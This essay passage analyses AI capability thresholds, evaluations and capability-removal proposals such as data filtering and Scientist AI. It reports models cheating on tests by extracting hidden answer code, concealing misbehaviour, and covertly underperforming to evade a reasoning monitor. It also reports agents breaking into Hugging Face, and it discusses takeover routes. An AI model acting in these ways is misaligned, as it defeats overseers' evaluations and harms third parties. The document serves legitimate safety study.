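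The wording of such a threshold determines how many capabilities a model needs to cross it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic's description of CB-2 used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could give a team valuable help with one difficult step without being able to replace its specialists. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

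Anthropic cleared its next two models largely by comparing them with more capable ones. Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that it doesn't reach the higher thresholds either. It used the same reasoning for Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October. This reasoning works if the stronger model is at least as good at every relevant capability. Haiku 5.5 is a partial exception, because it beat two larger models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic responded that Haiku was weak in other necessary areas, since it had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences and struggled with long, open-ended research.

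### METR and automated AI research

Outside evaluators use inability arguments too. METR (2026) concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. METR had planned to rely partly on its time-horizon measure, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer.

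The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Arguing from the trend is reasonable when progress is steady, but it would fail for the first model that broke the trend, when an accurate assessment would matter most.

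OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places the model below High in self-improvement, but treats it as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

METR focused on capability because it thinks the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from current models is limited more by what they can do than by how well they behave. It had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and it was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such problems. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which did not require the ability to automate AI research. METR's conclusion may have been correct, but it concerned a different route to harm.

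### What a low score can hide

A model may score badly because it refuses to answer. Astra scored 63% on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, below the experts' 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI used the higher figure because a user might get around the refusals. For some tests of Critical capability, OpenAI used a version of the model that it had trained not to refuse.

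Deliberate failure is harder to correct for. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is evidence that it can underperform covertly, not that it tends to. Still, Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Their suggested check, training the model on examples of success and testing it again, has become more important.

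Even an accurate score measures only the model, and the user may have the capabilities the model lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, places that model below CB-2 as well. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 5* that a skilled user can make up for the weaknesses Anthropic cites.

Existing software can also supply a capability that a model lacks. In a test that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra designed DNA sequences to attract certain proteins, and its designs beat those of a freely available program in only 11% of cases. A scientist could make up for this apparent weakness by using the free program for this step and Astra for the others. Evaluators therefore need to test a model together with the best tools its users could get. OpenAI did this in some of its newer tests by giving Astra specialised biological models. The example doesn't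 show that Astra is dangerous, because the free program does one narrow task that is a long way from designing a pathogen.

### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Thresholds set separately for each capability can miss an attack that combines moderate capabilities. Suppose a company thinks that hacking and persuasion each become dangerous on their own at 9 on some scale. An intruder who can talk an employee into revealing a password may need only a 6 in each to complete the attack. A model with a 7 in both could therefore carry out the attack without crossing either threshold.

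Small risks can also add up without any interaction between capabilities. If a company accepts a 1% annual chance of disaster in each of five domains, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9% a year. In their cyber example, Goemans and colleagues assume that acceptable risks remain acceptable when added together. They note that a full safety case would have to justify this assumption, probably with help from outside assessors.

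OpenAI and Anthropic consider some combinations. OpenAI's analysis of cyber threats includes users who spread a harmful project over several accounts or sessions so that each step looks permissible. Its biological analysis follows a threat from start to finish and considers which steps would hold back different attackers. Anthropic estimates an overall "alignment risk", the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend. In August 2026 it raised this estimate from very low to low because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's evaluations, reports that since February 2026 the company has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk.

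None of these assessments includes a threshold for a combination of domains, such as moderate hacking with moderate persuasion. OpenAI gives Astra a level in three domains, and persuasion is not one of them. An overall judgement of risk could account for such combinations, but outsiders would find it harder to check than a test score.

### Why companies still use one domain at a time

Thresholds for combinations would be hard to set. The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities has nine items, which form 36 pairs and 502 groups of two or more. Evaluators would need to know which groups matter and how strong each capability has to be when the others are present. A company can start testing for cyber capability without answering these questions. An easier compromise would be to lower the threshold in one domain when a model is already strong in another that could help with the first.

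A single-domain threshold can also trigger safeguards before a model has every capability in a combination. In the invented takeover route used earlier, models become able to hack in 2029 and to acquire resources in 2036. A company with a threshold for hacking would strengthen its safeguards seven years before the route opened, without even needing to know that the route existed. This works only if at least one of the necessary capabilities has a threshold low enough for a model to cross before it has all the others.

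Some of the safeguards also help against routes to catastrophe in other domains. After the July attack and the cyber findings about Astra, OpenAI encrypted the model's files, isolated its development systems more strictly and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. These measures make it harder for a thief to steal the model and for the model to copy itself or act without permission, whatever the goal.

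The drawback is that a company may restrict a model that could not have completed any dangerous route. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it passed three of four written tests of laboratory knowledge, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI acknowledges that studies of people doing laboratory work might change this conclusion, and the trial with novices found no clear gain from 2025 models. If the restriction proves unnecessary, some biologists will have lost useful help.

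An early threshold can still leave little time before a model reaches the next one. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and Astra reached Critical about seven months later.

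## Deep Ignorance and attempts to remove one necessary capability

A developer can try to build a model without a dangerous capability instead of testing whether the model happens to lack it. If a route to catastrophe requires several capabilities at once, removing any one of them blocks that route, so the developer can choose the easiest to remove. Blocking every known route requires removing a cut set, which is a set of capabilities that includes at least one required by each route.

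### Finding the cut sets

These are the three routes used earlier to calculate the first dangerous date.

| Route | Required capabilities |
|---|---|
| Autonomous takeover | hacking, planning, persuasion, acquiring resources |
| Attack on infrastructure | hacking, planning |
| Engineered pathogen | biological design, help with laboratory work |

To block all three, a developer has to remove at least one capability from each row. Removing hacking or planning blocks the attack on infrastructure, and either removal also blocks takeover. The pathogen route has nothing in common with the other two, so it needs a removal of its own. That leaves four cut sets with no unnecessary members:

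- hacking and biological design
- hacking and help with laboratory work
- planning and biological design
- planning and help with laboratory work

None of these cut sets includes persuasion or acquiring resources. A developer who removed both would block takeover but leave the other two routes open. If the pathogen route also required planning, removing planning alone would block all three routes, as the weakest-link argument's fourth premise assumes.

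Fewer cut sets remain when human attackers supply some of the capabilities themselves. If they can plan, removing planning from the AI no longer blocks the attack on infrastructure. If they also have laboratory skills, the only remaining cut set is to remove both hacking and biological design.

Attempts to remove a capability can also fail. Suppose each attempt has an independent 90% chance of working. Trying to remove hacking and biological design then has an 81% chance of blocking all three routes. Trying to remove planning and laboratory help as well raises this to 98%, because a route now stays open only if two attempts both fail.

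Even if a capability stays removed from one model, it also has to be removed from every other model that people can get. If one developer releases an equally capable model with the capability intact, an attacker can use that one. And removing a cut set, meaning a set of capabilities that blocks every known route to catastrophe, may not block a route that nobody has listed.

### Models that never learned the biology

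In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning information related to biological weapons by leaving it out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These models are small and weak by current standards.

The filter could work in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list of biological keywords, and more than 90% of the documents contained too few to need further review. A small language model could then classify the rest by meaning, so that harmless biology stayed in the training data. For most of the training, however, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, about 8% of the total.

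O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology. The questions are a proxy for hazardous information, and many are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for chance. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense.

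Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, so Deep Ignorance also measured how long the gap lasted. It withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much training in absolute terms. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing power, since making the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, but nobody has measured how much protection that difficulty gives.

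The protection is much weaker when the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed stored knowledge but not the ability to read and reason about biology.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model, which limits the uplift. This applies more to experts than to novices, who may not understand the paper. A company could also use this weakness to its advantage by giving vetted biologists access to a database of restricted papers and letting everyone else use the same model without the database. This works only if the company keeps control of the model.

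A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, partly addresses this weakness by training a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Models trained this way failed even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either did alone, but no combination withstood every attack tested.

### Other filters and unlearning

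At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried filtering for a wider range of weapons. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model on the rest. Filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over chance. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, programming, prose or maths.

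This effect looks much smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two are hard to compare because Anthropic's unfiltered model was already close to chance and a stricter filter would have removed more. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether further training or information in the prompt would restore the lost performance.

Deep Ignorance found that it is hard to tell in advance whether a filter will work. One of the paper's classifiers was the best at recognising harmful AI-written test documents. But when it was used as a second check on real training data, the model trained on that data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter.

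Removing individual tokens from the training data is more precise than removing whole documents. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers at Anthropic and Stanford, tested this using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With filtering, a model of 1.8 billion parameters would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level in medicine, while its performance in related fields fell only a little.

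If developers' effective computing power grew fourfold a year, a factor of 7,000 would mean a delay of a little over six years. In the calculation of the first dangerous date, this kind of filtering makes t(c, r) later for one capability. The delay applies only to developers who filter, and the estimate assumes that the factor is the same for larger models.

If a model already has the knowledge, a developer can train it to lose that knowledge, which is called unlearning. This takes much less compute than training a new model. But according to Chen and colleagues, unlearning often leaves the knowledge recoverable or damages other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite research suggesting that this kind of training typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a capability that remains. Even adapting a model to unrelated work can weaken the protection, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*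 kept theirs.

This durability also supports an inability argument, because a model that stays weak after determined retraining is probably not just withholding what it knows.

Filtering seems to work much less well on behaviour than on facts. Models that other researchers trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. They have not tested this explanation. If it is correct, filtering will probably fail for a capability such as persuasion, which a model can learn from almost any kind of writing.

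### Keeping three properties apart

Some proposals would withhold something much broader than a body of knowledge. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine three properties:

- autonomy, meaning that a system carries out complex tasks without much human oversight
- generality, meaning that it can do many kinds of task and learn new ones
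- intelligence, meaning that it performs at the level of human experts

Aguirre, a physicist, would let developers build systems that are strong in one or two of three properties: intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Holding back any one property would block the routes to catastrophe that need all three, so a developer could choose which one to leave out.

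He would enforce this partly through the courts. The developer of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even after taking care to prevent it. Companies could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control it. The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, adds tiers of regulation. A system strong in two properties would need an approved safety case and independent audits before release. One strong in all three would also need government approval before training. Governments would ban any system above a cap on computing power, initially 10²⁷ operations for training, until they agreed to lift the cap.

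Aguirre acknowledges that the three properties aren't independent, and that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. It may be especially difficult to build a very general and intelligent system that nobody can easily make autonomous, so he counts a system as autonomous if people could easily make it so. He also acknowledges that the computing cap would weaken as software improved. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the same cap would allow the equivalent of almost 100 times as much computing power after five years.

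Aguirre wrote the essay in March 2025, when he could still describe autonomy as lagging. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 ran joint projects for days without supervision, so regulators might now have to remove autonomy from existing products.

Keeping the properties apart also protects less against misuse than against takeover. A passive system can still give expert help to someone who supplies the goal and carries out the plan. Aguirre therefore wants strict limits on the release of powerful models.

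### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would build AI with intelligence but without agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. The "Scientist AI" that he and colleagues proposed in 2025 would explain what it observes and estimate how likely events are. A later overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divides agency into a system's possible actions, its pursuit of goals and its intelligence. Their design limits the system's actions and goal pursuit while trying to increase its intelligence.

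*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could achieve this. Software first labels most of the training text as claims by particular people. If a newspaper reports that a bridge is safe, the model learns that the newspaper said so and has to infer whether the bridge is safe. The aim is for the model to explain why people say things, lie or seek power without learning to imitate them.

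The training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. If it did, a model that forecasts elections could learn to make forecasts that change the result. By contrast, developers train today's chatbots partly on whether people like their answers.

The safety argument is also conjunctive, because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As an invented example, suppose a disaster requires 20 errors to point in the same direction, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 do is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If training pushed the errors in the same direction, they would not be independent, and the chance could be far higher. Bengio and colleagues prove that dangerous predictors are unlikely, but they assume that such predictors are rare to begin with and that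 training doesn't favour them. They also specify what the labelling software must do but don't provide a finished method.

The proof covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. People could also still use the predictor as part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that someone might do so without safeguards, for military or economic reasons. People and other software can therefore supply the missing capability.

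### What customers would give up

Aguirre accepts that his plan would delay cures for diseases, which he considers a real drawback. He thinks expert humans with good tools would still achieve most of what people want from AI, and that humanity could build more powerful systems later if it learned to make them safe.

Companies would more immediately give up the chance to sell AI that replaces workers. Aguirre argues that they are investing so heavily because of this chance, since autonomous, general and intelligent systems could replace workers one for one. Labour accounts for a large share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. An AI that needs constant supervision is worth less to an employer, who still has to pay the supervisor.

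A Scientist AI on its own has the same drawback, since somebody has to act on its answers. LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Aguirre puts annual investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues say that competition between companies, and between countries, favours systems that act more independently. A developer that held back alone would lose customers to its competitors.

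One compromise is to use the predictor as a check on ordinary agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software update. The predictor would forecast the consequences, and the whole system would have other controls and independent checks around it. Customers would keep their agent but might have to wait for approval, and some useful actions would be blocked. This removes less than the original proposal does, because the agent would still have its dangerous capabilities. Safety would therefore depend on the predictor's accuracy and on nobody bypassing it.

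### Choosing a capability to remove

A capability is a good candidate for removal if useful work doesn't depend on it, models have trouble relearning it, users can't easily supply it, and many routes to catastrophe need it. The table applies these four tests to planning, persuasion and biological knowledge.

| Test | Planning | Persuasion | Biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable from useful work | no | partly | mostly |
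| Hard to relearn | probably not | probably not | moderately |
| Hard for users to supply | no, but takeover has no user | only at large scale | for novices more than experts |
| Shared by many routes | yes | several | only biological ones |

Biological knowledge does best on the first two tests, because most customers never need detailed virology and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their other abilities. Removing it makes the models less useful to biologists, some of whom need the same facts to develop vaccines. Chen and colleagues found that when a filter was too aggressive, performance fell most in chemistry and biology.

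The answer to the third test depends on the user. An expert may already know the missing facts or can put them in the prompt. A novice may not know what to look for, and in the laboratory trial many novices failed to make a workable plan even with AI. Filtering could therefore widen the gap between novices and experts, which helps if the main worry is that many more people will attempt an attack. But it does not address cyberattacks, or probably most routes to takeover.

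Persuasion is harder to separate from useful work, because teaching, selling and explaining a diagnosis all involve changing what people believe. Nobody in these studies tried to filter it out, and the results with toxic text are discouraging. A human con artist can supply persuasion for one conversation but not for a million at once. Scale is also what a company can restrict without removing the capability. Limits on the length and speed of replies were enough to remove AI's lead over elite debaters, and a company could impose them on political conversations on its own service, though answers would be slower and less detailed.

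Even if a developer successfully removed one capability, that would block fewer routes to catastrophe than the number that use it. Many routes that use persuasion, for example, could use hacking instead, so the developer would have to remove both to block them.

Planning appears on the most lists of necessary capabilities, and in an autonomous takeover no human would do the planning for the model. That makes it the most valuable capability to remove. It is also the hardest to give up, because a model running a long software project has to break the work into steps, notice when one fails and find another way, and an attacker needs the same skills. Even if developers can separate some capabilities whose benchmark scores rise together, the useful and dangerous versions of planning may be the same capability.

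Planning ability may also be easy to restore after a developer removes it. In 2025 Aguirre estimated an 85% chance that AI would reach human-level planning through a combination of existing models and other known techniques. Software around a model can keep track of a plan that the model would lose, so if a developer weakened a model's planning, customers might rebuild it for ordinary business reasons.

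Aguirre therefore considers a partial removal, in which an AI plans only a short way ahead, as do Bengio and colleagues. A system that had to return to a person after each hour of work could still write code or analyse data. It would be less useful to a company that wanted to leave it alone for a week, and the hourly check would protect people only if whoever did it could recognise a step in a longer plan.
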